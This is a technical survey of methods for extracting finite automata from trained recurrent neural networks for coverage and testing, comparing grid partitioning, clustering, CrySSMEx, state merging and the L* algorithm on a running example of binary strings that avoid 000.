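# Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks for coverage and testing

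## Recurrent networks, finite automata and what a tester needs from them

Automaton extraction means building a finite automaton that reproduces, exactly or approximately, the behaviour of a trained recurrent neural network (RNN). An RNN reads a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a vector of real numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Engineers have used the common types, the LSTM and the GRU, for speech, text and other sequential data. A finite automaton also reads a sequence one symbol at a time, but it has only finitely many states, so a person can draw it, count its states and transitions, and compare it with a specification.

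Jacobsson (2006), in *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, traces both recurrent networks and finite automata back to McCulloch and Pitts, who in 1943 described finite automata as networks of binary neurons. Extraction from trained networks began with Giles and colleagues in 1991, according to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers* (2026), and the early work mostly served to find out what a network had learned. In *DeepCruiser*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2018) presented what they described as the first test criteria designed for RNNs, which they based on a state-transition model of the network.

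### The network as a state machine

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2018), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, define a network that accepts or rejects strings by two functions. The update function g takes the current hidden state and the next symbol, coded as a vector, and returns the next hidden state:

h(t+1) = g(h(t), x(t+1))

The classifier f takes a hidden state and returns accept or reject. The network starts from a fixed hidden state h(0), applies g once per symbol to update it, and classifies the string by applying f to the final state. Since every prefix of a string is also a string, f can classify the prefix read so far at each step. LSTMs and GRUs differ from simpler RNNs in how g works, but nothing below depends on that difference.

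After training, the weights are constant, so the same string always leads to the same hidden vector h and the same verdict. Whatever the network does next depends on the past only through the current h. The network is therefore a deterministic state machine with hidden vectors as states. Weiss and colleagues call it a "deterministic, though possibly infinite, state machine", because h ranges over real vectors and each new prefix may lead to a vector that no earlier prefix has reached. Jacobsson notes that a computer stores numbers with finite precision, which makes the number of states finite. In practice the number is still too large to be manageable, since a hidden state of 100 numbers at 32 bits each has 2^3200 possible bit patterns.

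Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, watched the automaton extracted from an RNN shrink during training on a very simple task until it was small enough to draw. They trained an RNN with one recurrent layer of 100 units to output whether the number of ones in a binary string is even or odd, using all strings up to length 10. At each stage of training, they extracted an automaton by treating each prefix's hidden vector as a state and each symbol as a transition to the vector that follows. Two prefixes share a state if they end on the same vector, because the network treats them identically from then on.

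Early in training this automaton had few states and random outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each training prefix, which amounts to memorising the data. About when the training loss reached zero, states began to merge, and they kept merging until the automaton was finite. At that point the network's error also vanished on long strings, including strings of 10,000 symbols, although it had been trained on only ten symbols at a time.

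Extraction methods usually allow different hidden-state vectors to count as the same automaton state. Some divide the hidden-state space into regions and treat each region as one state. Others, such as the L* algorithm, build the automaton from the network's responses to queries.

### Finite automata and the running example

A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) consists of an alphabet Σ, a finite set of states Q, a start state q0, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives exactly one next state for each state and symbol. The automaton accepts a string if the transitions lead from q0 to a state in F. A set of strings is a regular language if some DFA accepts exactly those strings. Many simple sets are not regular, and the standard example is the set of balanced strings of parentheses. Checking whether a string is balanced requires keeping track of the nesting depth,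 which has no upper limit, so a finite number of states is not enough.

The running example is the set of binary strings that do not contain 000. A DFA for this set only has to track how many consecutive zeros it has just read and whether 000 has already appeared.

| State | Strings that lead to it | Verdict | Next state on 0 | Next state on 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q0 (start) | no 000 so far; empty, or ending in 1 | accept | q1 | q0 |
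| q1 | no 000 so far; exactly one trailing 0 | accept | q2 | q0 |
| q2 | no 000 so far; exactly two trailing 0s | accept | q3 | q0 |
| q3 | 000 has occurred | reject | q3 | q3 |

The automaton has four states and, with two symbols, eight transitions. Both transitions from q3 return to it, because no later symbol can remove 000 from a string. The language is the fourth of the Tomita grammars, seven small languages from 1982 that extraction researchers adopted as their benchmark. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) still uses them to compare its method with earlier ones. The grammars are easy targets, and the largest needs only five states.

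No DFA for this language can have fewer than four states, because prefixes that lead to different states in the table are never equivalent. Two prefixes are equivalent if every continuation gets the same verdict after both. For example, 10 and 0110 are equivalent because both end in a single zero, so any continuation breaks the rule after both or after neither. Appending 00 shows that 1 and 10 are not equivalent, since it gives 100, which is allowed, and 1000, which is not. Similarly, appending 0 separates 10 from 100. The three continuations needed to tell all four states apart are the empty string, 0 and 00.

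By the Myhill–Nerode theorem of 1957, a language is regular exactly when its prefixes fall into finitely many equivalence classes. The smallest DFA for the language, called the minimal DFA, has one state for each class and is unique up to the names of the states. Minimality matters for a tester because a larger automaton for the same language can contain duplicate states, which inflate any count of states tested without adding behaviour.

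In the parity experiment, van Rossem and Saxe found that all 103,460 pairs of prefixes the network merged were equivalent, meaning that they agreed on every possible future output. But trained networks do produce duplicate states. Van Rossem and Saxe's theory predicts that equivalent short prefixes may stay separate when longer ones merge, which leaves redundant states in an automaton that already gives the right answers. A standard minimisation algorithm removes them.

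There is also a theoretical reason to expect a good network to contain the target automaton. According to *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Casey proved in 1996 that an RNN which robustly learns a regular language must organise its state space to correspond with the automaton for that language. However, a tester does not know in advance whether the network has robustly learned anything, and usually wants to test it for that reason.

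### Coverage and the oracle

Testing ordinary software relies on a structure that shows what the tests have not yet reached and on a source of correct answers, and a neural network supplies neither.

Coverage is the share of a set of items that a test suite has exercised, and that set is the coverage universe. In conventional software, the items are the program's statements, branches and paths (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*). A hand-written checker for the running example would contain a counter and a line that rejects the string when the counter reaches three. A branch coverage tool would report if no test had made that line run.

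The program that evaluates an RNN has no such line, only a loop that multiplies matrices and applies a few fixed functions, and the strings 11 and 000 both run through all of it. The rule about zeros, if the network has learned it, is in the weights. Code coverage tells a tester little about neural networks in general. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) found that for most of the systems it tested, one randomly picked input reached 100% code coverage but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. It proposed measuring neuron coverage instead, counting a neuron as covered once its output exceeds a threshold.

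Coverage scores based on counting neurons work poorly for recurrent networks. A tester can unroll an RNN by writing out one copy of the network for each input symbol, then treat the copies as layers of an ordinary network. Du and colleagues object that this ignores the internal states, and that strings of different lengths give unrolled networks with different numbers of layers. The denominator of the coverage score therefore changes with the length of the input.

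An extracted automaton has a fixed number of states and transitions, so coverage can be measured as a fraction of a known total. The running example has four states and eight transitions. The test string 10110 visits q0 and q1 and uses three of the eight transitions. From the states and transitions not yet covered, a tester can tell that no test has contained two zeros in a row. The known total also lets the tester see when to stop. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) includes a known upper bound among the properties that a coverage measure should have, because a measure without one cannot serve as a stopping criterion.

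Full coverage can take only one test and reveal little about whether the network is correct. The string 10100100001 uses all eight transitions, but a tester who looks only at the final verdict sees one rejection, and a network that rejects everything would pass the same test. Coverage measures only what the tests exercised, so someone still has to check the answers.

A test oracle decides whether an output observed in a test is correct. In the running example, a one-line search for 000 is enough. In practical uses of neural networks, the oracle is often a person who has to judge unlabelled inputs. Pei and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where even a security professional has trouble judging a file without running it. They instead compared several independently built systems and suspected an error wherever the systems disagreed. Another common workaround is metamorphic testing,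 in which the tester changes an input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, adding faint background noise to a recording should not change the transcript. Neither method has solved the problem. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) still lists the oracle problem and the lack of reliable criteria for ending a test among the major limits on testing systems that learn.

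An automaton seemed to help here too. Reading a small one and judging its rules is much less work than judging thousands of strings. If a formal specification exists, a program can compare the extracted DFA with the specification's DFA completely by stepping through both in parallel. For two four-state machines, it checks at most sixteen pairs of states, and the result holds for strings of every length. Nobody can do this with the network itself. Jacobsson therefore listed verifying the network against requirements among the goals of extraction, explicitly mentioning software testing, and hoped that it would allow RNNs to be used in safety-critical applications.

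This second promise is shakier than the first, because the automaton comes from the very network under test.

### The language, the network and the automaton

Let L be the target language, the set of strings that the developers want the network to accept. Let R be the trained network and A the automaton extracted from it. Comparing R with L measures correctness, while comparing A with R measures fidelity, which is how often the two agree on strings from a stated distribution. Published work also compares A with L, but the result is harder to interpret.

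Suppose that R handles the running example correctly except that a later 1 after 000 makes it accept again. It then rejects only strings that end in 000, and wrongly accepts 0001. A perfectly faithful extraction returns the table above with one changed entry, a transition from q3 to q0 on the symbol 1. This automaton does poorly against L, but it is what the tester needs because the changed entry shows the bug. A less faithful extraction might miss the fault and return the original table, which agrees with L on every string and therefore hides the bug.

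The second case is plausible, since Jacobsson reports several studies in which extracted machines generalised better than the networks they came from. This is good news for someone who wants to recover the rules of a domain, but for a tester it means that A and R disagree on some strings, and that R tends to be wrong on them. Jacobsson also notes that no study up to then had measured fidelity separately from accuracy on the task. Most studies used networks that had learned their task well, for which the two measures are nearly equal.

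Networks that only appear to have learned their task are common enough, however. Weiss and colleagues trained an LSTM to recognise simple email addresses, and it reached 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. Their extraction procedure soon found that the network accepted 25.net, which has no @ sign, so R did not match L. In the same experiment, A also did not match R. The last automaton extracted before the time limit had 134 states and did little better than chance on the training strings. The network had classified all of those strings correctly, so the automaton's errors on them came from the extraction and are not evidence against the network.

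A fidelity score can mislead unless the distribution of the test strings is stated. Among random binary strings of length 100, fewer than 3 in 10,000 are free of 000. If a network perfectly recognizes the strings without 000, a single-state automaton that rejects everything would still agree with it on more than 99.9% of these random strings, and a tester would learn nothing from that automaton. Weiss and colleagues compared their automata with the networks on random strings of several lengths and on the training sets, which they had balanced between accepted and rejected strings where they could.

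## Extraction by dividing up the hidden-state space

The oldest extraction methods start by partitioning the hidden-state space into regions and treating each region as one state. To find a transition, the extraction program takes a hidden vector from one region, feeds the network a symbol, and checks which region the next vector falls in. Jacobsson reduces nearly all the methods he reviewed to four steps: partition the space, run the network to generate states and outputs, build the automaton from the transitions that occur, and minimise it. He classifies the methods mainly by how they draw the regions, what kind of automaton they produce, and whether they search all possible inputs or only sample the network's behaviour on some set of strings.

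The approach assumes that the hidden vectors of a network trained on a regular language tend to fall into well-formed groups that correspond to the states of the minimal DFA. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) calls this the "clustering hypothesis". Researchers in the late 1980s saw such groups when they clustered the hidden vectors of networks trained on strings from a small automaton. They also found networks that had learned the task but whose groups did not match the automaton's states, probably because one state can occupy several groups. Kolen objected in 1993 that how the hidden-state space is divided can even change what kind of machine is extracted.

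### Cutting every dimension into equal intervals

Giles, Miller and colleagues, in *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained second-order networks on small regular grammars and extracted automata from them both during and after training. A simple RNN adds a weighted sum of its hidden values to a weighted sum of its inputs. A second-order network multiplies each hidden value by each input value and takes a weighted sum of the products:

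h_i(t+1) = s( Σ_j Σ_k W_ijk · h_j(t) · x_k(t+1) )

Here s is a function that maps the sum into the range from 0 to 1. If the input vector has a 1 for the current symbol and a 0 for every other, only the products with the current symbol remain. Each symbol therefore has its own weight matrix, much as each symbol in a DFA's table has its own column of next states. This probably helps explain why second-order networks were so common in early work on formal languages. Watrous and Kuhn (1991) also used them in *Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks* and demonstrated their own extraction method.

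Omlin and Giles published the best-known form of the grid method in 1996. For a network with N hidden values, it works as follows:

1. Set q to 2. Cut the range of each hidden value into q equal intervals, which divides the space into q^N cells.
2. Make the cell that contains the start vector h(0) the start state, with h(0) as its representative.
3. Feed the network every symbol from the representative. If the next vector falls in a new cell, make that cell a state and this vector its representative, and let the network's verdict on the vector decide whether the state accepts. If the cell is already a state, add a transition to it and drop the vector.
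4. Repeat step 3 for each new state in the order of discovery (a breadth-first search) until no new cells turn up.
5. Minimise the automaton.
6. Run it on the training set. If it gets any string wrong, increase q and start again.

Each cell has only one representative, and the search tries every symbol on it, so the automaton is always deterministic and has a transition from every state on every symbol.

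A made-up network for the running example shows the effect of q. Its single hidden number starts at 0, and each zero in the input adds 0.3 until the number reaches 0.9, where it stays. A one resets the number to 0 if it is still below 0.9.

| Hidden value | Next value on 0 | Next value on 1 | Verdict | Cell, q = 2 | Cell, q = 3 | Cell, q = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | accept | 1 | 1 | 1 |
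| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0 | accept | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | accept | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | reject | 2 | 3 | 4 |

With q = 2, the search starts at the value 0 in cell 1. The symbol 0 leads to 0.3, which is also in cell 1, and the symbol 1 leads back to the value 0. The search finds no new cell, so it stops with a one-state automaton that accepts everything. The same happens with q = 3. If the training set contains any string with 000, both automata fail the check. With q = 4, each of the four values has its own cell, and the search finds the correct four-state DFA.

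Every larger q gives the same result, because the cells are then narrower than the gaps between the values. In 1992, Omlin, Giles and Miller used this kind of stability to judge a network without a test set. If the automata for increasing q all reduced to the same minimal DFA, they took it as a sign that the network would generalise well. In 1997, Blair and Pollack concluded that a network was not behaving like a finite automaton if the number of states kept growing as the grid became finer.

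Giles and his co-workers extracted automata repeatedly while a network was learning. If training succeeded, the extracted automaton eventually became equivalent to the one that had generated the training strings. Most of these experiments used regular languages with few symbols, although later work applied the method to financial data converted into symbols. According to Jacobsson, almost every later paper that introduced a new method cited *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks* (Giles, Miller and colleagues, 1992), and in 2006 its method was still the only one that other researchers had used widely.

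The rule for choosing q has a drawback for testing because it compares the automaton with the training labels instead of with the network. Suppose the made-up network has the fault from the earlier example, so that a 1 after 000 takes it from 0.9 back to 0. With q = 4 or more, the search finds an automaton that reproduces the fault exactly. But if the training set contains 0001, correctly labelled as a reject, this automaton fails the check, and so does every other automaton the search finds, however large q becomes. A tester would therefore replace the training labels with the network's own classifications of the same strings.

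### The number of cells

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of hidden values. For a network with 8 hidden values, a grid with q = 3 has 3^8 = 6,561 cells. With 50 hidden values, even the coarsest grid, q = 2, has 2^50 cells, or about 1.1 quadrillion. Weiss and colleagues point out that the original demonstration used networks with 8 hidden values, while current networks have hundreds or thousands.

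The program only has to list the cells that the search reaches, which Jacobsson notes are usually a small fraction of the total. But many of these cells can represent the same underlying state. Suppose that 10 of the 50 hidden values stay close to 0.5, the boundary between the two intervals, without affecting which strings the network accepts. Each value can fall on either side, so a single state of the minimal DFA may be spread over up to 1,024 cells. Minimisation would merge these cells, but only after the search had explored them all, running the network for one step for every cell and symbol.

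A finer grid divides every dimension across the whole space, even if only two vectors in one cell need to be separated. Increasing q, the number of intervals per dimension, from 2 to 3 may separate them, but in 50 dimensions it multiplies the number of cells by more than 600 million.

Even a tiny network can require a fine grid. Jacobsson trained networks with two hidden units to predict the next symbol in strings of n a's followed by n b's, for n up to 10. The grid typically needed at least 40 × 40 cells to give a machine that behaved like the network, and that machine had between 25 and 70 states, compared with 11 for Jacobsson's own method.

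### Two vectors in one region

With q = 2 and q = 3, the grid method failed on the made-up network because it put 0 and 0.3 in the same cell, although they behave differently. On the symbol 0, the value 0 leads to 0.3, which is in the same cell, while 0.3 leads to 0.6, which is in the next one. A DFA state can have only one transition for each symbol. The grid method keeps the representative's transition and misses the other because it drops the second vector without running the network from it on any symbol.

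The automaton therefore depends on which vector reached the cell first. With q = 3 and 0 as the representative of cell 1, it accepts every string. If 0.3 were the representative, one zero would lead from cell 1 to cell 2 and another to the rejecting cell 3, so the automaton would reject every string that contains 00. The first automaton wrongly accepts some strings, and the second wrongly rejects some. In a real network, two vectors may reach a cell after the same number of symbols, and the representative then depends on the order in which the program tries the symbols of the alphabet.

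Vectors in the same cell can also differ in whether the network accepts them. With q = 2, cell 2 contains 0.6, which the network accepts, and 0.9, which it rejects. Jacobsson found such a cell in an illustration of the original algorithm, where the whole cell was again classified by its first vector.

Sampling methods are less likely to miss such conflicts because they run the network on a set of strings and record every transition between regions, including different transitions from the same region on the same symbol. To resolve the conflicts, Watrous and Kuhn split and merged the intervals of individual hidden units. Jacobsson finds this procedure vaguely described, and it may need decisions by the user. Manolios and Fanelli redrew the regions from new random starting points until no conflict remained, though this was not guaranteed to happen. Schellhammer and colleagues, who worked with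 natural-language data in 1998, kept only the most frequent transition. Tiňo and Vojtek kept all the transitions and assigned them probabilities.

Schellhammer and colleagues lost little accuracy by discarding the rarer transition. Discarding it is riskier in testing, because a network's faults may well lie in transitions it seldom makes.

Sampling also leaves out transitions when a symbol never occurs in a region. Schellhammer and colleagues sent all missing transitions to an extra "rescue state", so the automaton could continue processing inputs that it otherwise could not have handled. A breadth-first search leaves out no transitions, but it can add many states that the network never visits in normal use. Jacobsson saw this with a network that predicted letters in random sequences of the syllables ba, dii and guuu. Such states may be clutter for some purposes, but a tester who cares about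 malformed input may want them.

### Clusters instead of cells

One way to avoid the exponential number of cells is to draw regions only where hidden vectors occur. The k-means algorithm does this by placing k centres in the space, assigning each vector to the nearest centre, moving each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeating the last two steps until the centres stop moving. This produces k regions, no matter how many hidden values the network has.

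Zeng, Goodman and Smyth used k-means for extraction in 1993. According to Jacobsson, they collected hidden vectors, clustered them, and then ran a breadth-first search using the centre of each cluster to represent it. Because the clusters are fixed before the search, the order of discovery no longer matters. However, two vectors in one cluster can still move to different clusters on the same input symbol. The automaton includes only the transition from the centre, which may be a point the network never reaches. They also adjusted the training so that the network would form clear clusters, which helps someone developing a new network but not a tester who has to examine an existing one.

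Cechin and colleagues used k-means and fuzzy clustering in 2003. In fuzzy clustering, a vector can belong to several clusters to different degrees. Other researchers tried self-organising maps and hierarchical clustering, and Jacobsson counted eight techniques in all. He found no study that compared them for this purpose.

The user still has to choose k, and even a large k does not guarantee a good result. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022), in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, used k-means as a baseline on networks trained on the seven Tomita languages. They set k to 20 and used majority votes to settle conflicts over each cluster's transitions and whether it accepts. The baseline found the correct DFA for six of the languages. For the seventh, `b*a*b*a*`, it returned a single-state DFA with 57% accuracy, little better than chance. That language needs only four states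 besides the rejecting one, so the problem was probably not too few clusters.

Jacobsson's more basic criticism is that standard clustering algorithms group vectors that lie close together, whereas an automaton needs groups of vectors that behave alike. The network's future behaviour may differ between two neighbouring vectors and be the same for two distant ones.

### Splitting where the model is uncertain

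Jacobsson's own method, CrySSMEx, uses the conflicts to decide where to draw boundaries. Its input is a record of the network's transitions, each consisting of a hidden vector, the symbol read, the output and the next hidden vector. The initial model has a single state that covers the whole space.

In each round, the program measures the model's uncertainty about the next output for every state and symbol. It uses conditional entropy, which is zero if only one output ever occurs and highest if all outputs are equally frequent. For each state with some uncertainty, the program picks the symbol with the highest entropy, collects the hidden vectors from which the network read that symbol, and labels them by the output that followed. It then splits the state's region by computing the mean vector for each label and assigning each vector to the nearest mean, and keeps splitting until the labels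 are separate. If a state's outputs are certain but its next state is not, the program labels the vectors by next state instead.

After splitting, the program merges any states that the data don't distinguish. The rounds continue until every transition in the model is certain. Because merging ignores distance, one state can cover several disconnected parts of the space.

The network trained on ba, dii and guuu is a small example. When the model has only one state, the network's prediction after the letter i is another i half the time and a consonant the other half. The prediction after u is less uncertain, since it is another u about two times in three. CrySSMEx therefore splits the state by what follows i first and deals with u later. It finished after three rounds.

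On the 100 networks trained on a's and b's, it always produced a deterministic model with 11 states, within 9 or 10 rounds. It also handled a network with 1,000 hidden units, far too many for any grid, and more than a million small random weights. After six rounds, it produced a 19-state model that reproduced the network's output on the whole recorded sequence. The output was whether the output unit's activation rose, fell or stayed the same.

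Jacobsson describes CrySSMEx as free of parameters, and it has no q or k to set. It also makes no random choices, so the same record always gives the same model. The user still has to choose the record and decide which outputs count as different. Deciding which outputs differ is easy for an accept-or-reject network. The choice of record matters a great deal, because the model covers only what the record contains. If the network never read a certain symbol in a certain state during recording, the model has no transition for that symbol from that state.

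The method can also fail if the record is too small. When Jacobsson used 10 strings of each length instead of 200, the program sometimes got stuck in a loop in which merging undid the previous splits. With longer strings, some networks made errors that depended on the past in complicated ways, and the number of states seemed to grow without end. The same happened with larger random weights in the network of 1,000 units. The user can stop the program at any point and keep the current model, which is only an approximation.

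An unfinished model can contain errors that the network does not make. In *Automated Abstraction of Dynamic Neural Systems for Natural Language Processing*, Jacobsson, Frank and Federici applied a variant of CrySSMEx to a network with 1,000 recurrent units that predicted the next word in an artificial language of 30 words. They recorded the network on 200 sentences, and its predictions were always grammatical. After one round, the extracted model had five states and assigned a small probability to an ungrammatical end of sentence. This error came from the partition, which was still too coarse, so a tester would have been wrong to report it as a bug in the network.

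The merging rule is another weak point. If the record contains nothing after a state, that state cannot be distinguished from any other, so it could merge with all of them. More generally, the data may distinguish state A from state C but not distinguish B from either. In his thesis, Jacobsson merged two states only if they were indistinguishable from exactly the same set of states. With Frank and Federici, he merged A, B and C together, which could collapse the entire model into one state. They acknowledged this risk but reported that the approach worked in their experiments.

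### Merging the states of a prefix tree

Merrill and Tsilivis start at the opposite end from CrySSMEx, with too many states, and only merge them. They sample a set of strings and build a prefix tree, an automaton with a separate state for each prefix. Each state stores the network's hidden vector after that prefix and whether the network accepts the prefix. Because the accept/reject labels come from the network, the tree reproduces the network's errors.

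At this stage the tree has merely memorised the sample. The program then compares pairs of states and merges two of them if they meet both of these conditions:

- The network gives both the same verdict.
- The cosine of the angle between their hidden vectors is greater than 1 − κ, where κ is a small number chosen by the user.

The merged state keeps the transitions of both original states. Merging a prefix with one of its own continuations creates a loop, which lets the automaton process strings longer than any in the sample. If a merged state has two transitions on the same symbol, the automaton is nondeterministic, but a standard construction converts it into an equivalent DFA. Finally, the program minimises the DFA.

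Alquézar and Sanfeliu used a similar method in 1994, building a prefix tree from the training strings and repeatedly merging the two closest states until the next merger would have caused an inconsistency. Merrill and Tsilivis instead use a fixed threshold, which they justify by saturation, the tendency of training to push hidden values towards the extremes of their range. Their networks compute these values with the tanh function, so the extremes are −1 and 1. The hidden vectors of a fully saturated network contain only −1s and 1s. There are finitely many such vectors, so the network is itself a finite automaton.

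Two different saturated vectors differ in at least one unit, and their cosine is then at most 1 − 2/d. With 100 units, that is 0.98. A threshold of 0.99, or κ = 0.01, therefore merges identical vectors and keeps all others apart. Real networks are only approximately saturated. If ε is the largest distance between a hidden vector and its saturated version, both scaled to length 1, Merrill and Tsilivis prove that merged vectors have the same saturated version as long as

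√κ < √2 · (1/√d − ε)

For 100 units and ε = 0, this allows any κ below 0.02. With ε = 0.05 the limit falls to 0.005, and when ε is 0.1 or more the proof covers no value of κ. Merrill and Tsilivis used κ = 0.01 in their experiments rather than computing it this way.

With 300 sampled strings of length 10, their method found the correct DFA for the first six Tomita languages, including the one in the running example, in all five runs. For the seventh, on which k-means had failed, it averaged 99.6% and found the exact DFA in three of the five runs. All the networks had 100% accuracy, so the experiment cannot show how well the method would work on a faulty network.

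State merging does not require the number of states to be fixed in advance, but the result depends on κ. On the second Tomita language, which consists of repetitions of ab, κ = 0.5 merged so many states that the automaton accepted only the empty string. With κ = 0.01 the automaton was correct but highly redundant, and minimisation reduced it to the correct two states. A small κ is therefore safer, because minimisation can remove duplicate states but cannot split states that were wrongly merged. However, if κ is so small that nothing merges, only the memorised tree remains. The order of merging can also change the automaton, because a merged state keeps the hidden vector of only one of the two original states. When κ is small, the two vectors are nearly the same and the order hardly matters.

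Further training can also make the correct DFA much easier to extract, even when the network's accuracy is already perfect. A network trained on the sixth Tomita language had perfect accuracy after both 2 and 20 epochs, but the method needed far fewer strings to extract the correct DFA after 20. For most of the languages, the number of states before minimisation also tended to fall with further training, which fits the merging that van Rossem and Saxe observed on the parity task.

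Vahed and Omlin extracted automata without partitioning the hidden-state space. They gave a learning algorithm only the network's classifications of all strings up to a certain length. On networks trained on a randomly generated ten-state DFA, this returned the correct automaton more often than the method of Giles and colleagues did. Jacobsson believed this was the only experimental comparison of extraction methods at the time. The drawback is that the number of strings grows exponentially with the maximum length. With two symbols, there are 2,047 strings of up to 10 symbols and more than two million of up to 20.

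## Extraction by asking the network questions

Vahed and Omlin's learning algorithm needed the network to classify every string up to a certain length. The L* algorithm needs far fewer classifications because it chooses which strings to classify. *Learning Regular Sets from Queries and Counterexamples* (Angluin, 1987) presented it as a way to learn an unknown regular language through two kinds of query. A membership query contains a string, and the answer is whether the string belongs to the language. An equivalence query contains a complete DFA, and the answer is either yes or a counterexample, which is a string on which the DFA and the language disagree. In extraction, the queries are about the set of strings that the trained network accepts, which may differ from the language it was trained to recognize.

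### L* on the running example

L* records the answers in an observation table. Each row is labeled with a prefix and each column with a suffix, and each cell shows whether the language contains the prefix followed by the suffix. The prefixes in the upper part of the table represent states. L* uses the lower part to find the transitions. It contains every one-symbol extension of an upper prefix that isn't already in the upper part. If two prefixes have the same row, no suffix tried so far distinguishes them, so L* treats them as the same state.

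Suppose a network has learned to accept exactly the strings without 000. The table starts with the empty string as its only upper row and only column. A plus means accept and a minus means reject.

| Prefix | Part | Suffix: empty |
|---|---|---|
| empty | upper | + |
| 0 | lower | + |
| 1 | lower | + |

L* can build a DFA once the table meets two conditions:

- The table is closed: every lower row also occurs in the upper part, so every transition leads to an existing state.
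- The table is consistent: if two upper prefixes have the same row, they still have the same row after the same symbol is appended to both. Otherwise one state would have two different next states on that symbol, which is the conflict that troubled the partitioning methods.

The starting table meets both conditions. All its rows are the same, so the first hypothesis has a single accepting state and accepts every string. The equivalence query returns the counterexample 000. L* adds 0, 00 and 000 to the upper part and their one-symbol extensions to the lower part.

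| Prefix | Part | Suffix: empty |
|---|---|---|
| empty | upper | + |
| 0 | upper | + |
| 00 | upper | + |
| 000 | upper | − |
| 1 | lower | + |
| 01 | lower | + |
| 001 | lower | + |
| 0000 | lower | − |
| 0001 | lower | − |

This table is closed but inconsistent. The prefixes 0 and 00 have the same row, but appending a zero to each gives 00, which the network accepts, and 000, which it rejects. The suffix 0 therefore separates the two prefixes, so L* adds it as a column.

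| Prefix | Part | Suffix: empty | Suffix: 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | upper | + | + |
| 0 | upper | + | + |
| 00 | upper | + | − |
| 000 | upper | − | − |
| 1 | lower | + | + |
| 01 | lower | + | + |
| 001 | lower | + | + |
| 0000 | lower | − | − |
| 0001 | lower | − | − |

The empty string and 0 still share a row, but appending a 0 to each gives 0 and 00, whose rows differ in the new column. L* puts the appended 0 in front of that column's suffix, 0, and adds the result, 00, as a third column.

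| Prefix | Part | Suffix: empty | Suffix: 0 | Suffix: 00 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| empty | upper | + | + | + |
| 0 | upper | + | + | − |
| 00 | upper | + | − | − |
| 000 | upper | − | − | − |
| 1 | lower | + | + | + |
| 01 | lower | + | + | + |
| 001 | lower | + | + | + |
| 0000 | lower | − | − | − |
| 0001 | lower | − | − | − |

The four upper rows now all differ, and every lower row matches one of them. For example, the row for 01 matches the row for the empty string, so the symbol 1 leads from the state for 0 back to the start. The hypothesis is the correct DFA, with the four upper prefixes standing for q0 to q3, so the next equivalence query returns yes.

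The run took two equivalence queries, plus membership queries for 19 of the 127 binary strings of up to six symbols. The three columns are the continuations needed to tell the four states apart.

L* would also reproduce the fault from the earlier example, in which a 1 after 000 makes the network accept again. The counterexample and the steps stay the same, but the row for 0001 now contains three pluses and matches the row for the empty string, so L* creates the faulty transition from q3 to q0. L* does not use the training labels, so they cannot bias the automaton towards the target language as they did when the grid method used them to choose q.

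If the answers to all queries fit a regular language, L* always ends with the minimal DFA for that language after polynomially many steps (*Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2020). The number of steps depends on the number of states in the minimal DFA and the length of the longest counterexample (Mayr, *Regular Inference over Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2019). The length matters because every prefix of a counterexample becomes a row. Weiss and colleagues describe a variant of L* that instead adds a suffix of the counterexample as a column.

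### The two queries on a network

Membership queries are easy to answer with a network, by running it on the string and checking whether it accepts. *Queries and Concept Learning* (Angluin, 1988) notes that they can be a problem when the answers come from a human expert. An expert can classify X-rays of potential tumours, but the learning program would first have to produce a realistic X-ray with the features the query is about. By contrast, any sequence of symbols from the alphabet is a valid input to an RNN, so L* can query any string its table requires.

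Equivalence queries are much harder because they concern infinitely many strings. A program could compare the hypothesis with a second DFA by stepping through both in parallel, but a network has too many states to step through completely. Weiss and colleagues consider the problem likely to be intractable and use an approximation.

The simplest way to approximate an equivalence query is to compare the network and the hypothesis on random strings. Another is to run a conformance test suite built from the hypothesis, as in conventional software testing. Weiss and colleagues instead use the network's hidden vectors to guide the search for a counterexample.

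### Searching with a coarse partition

The method divides the hidden-state space into regions, as the partitioning methods do, but uses the resulting automaton mainly to check the hypothesis automaton from L*. If the two automata classify a string differently, at least one is wrong, and running the network on that string shows which.

The check explores both automata in parallel:

1. Treat the whole hidden-state space as one region, and pair it with the start state of the hypothesis.
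2. Run the network for one step on every symbol, and make the same transitions in the hypothesis. Pair each region reached with the current state of the hypothesis. Continue from every new region, in breadth-first order.
3. If the network and the hypothesis give different verdicts on a string along the way, return the string as a counterexample. Weiss and colleagues call this a classification conflict.
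4. If a region is already paired with a different state of the hypothesis, there is a clustering conflict. Either find a counterexample or split the region and restart the search.
5. If no new regions turn up and no conflict remains, accept the hypothesis.

To settle a clustering conflict, the program uses the fact that L* only proposes minimal DFAs. Suppose the strings u and v lead to the same region of the partition but to different states of the hypothesis. Because the hypothesis is minimal, it accepts exactly one of u·s and v·s for some suffix s. The partition treats u and v as equivalent, which implies that u·s and v·s are either both accepted or both rejected.

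The program then runs the network on both strings. If the network and the hypothesis classify either string differently, that string is a counterexample. If their classifications match on both, the hidden vectors after u and v behave differently, so the region was too large. When several earlier strings have reached the region, the program appends s to each of them and splits the region only if none of the resulting strings is a counterexample.

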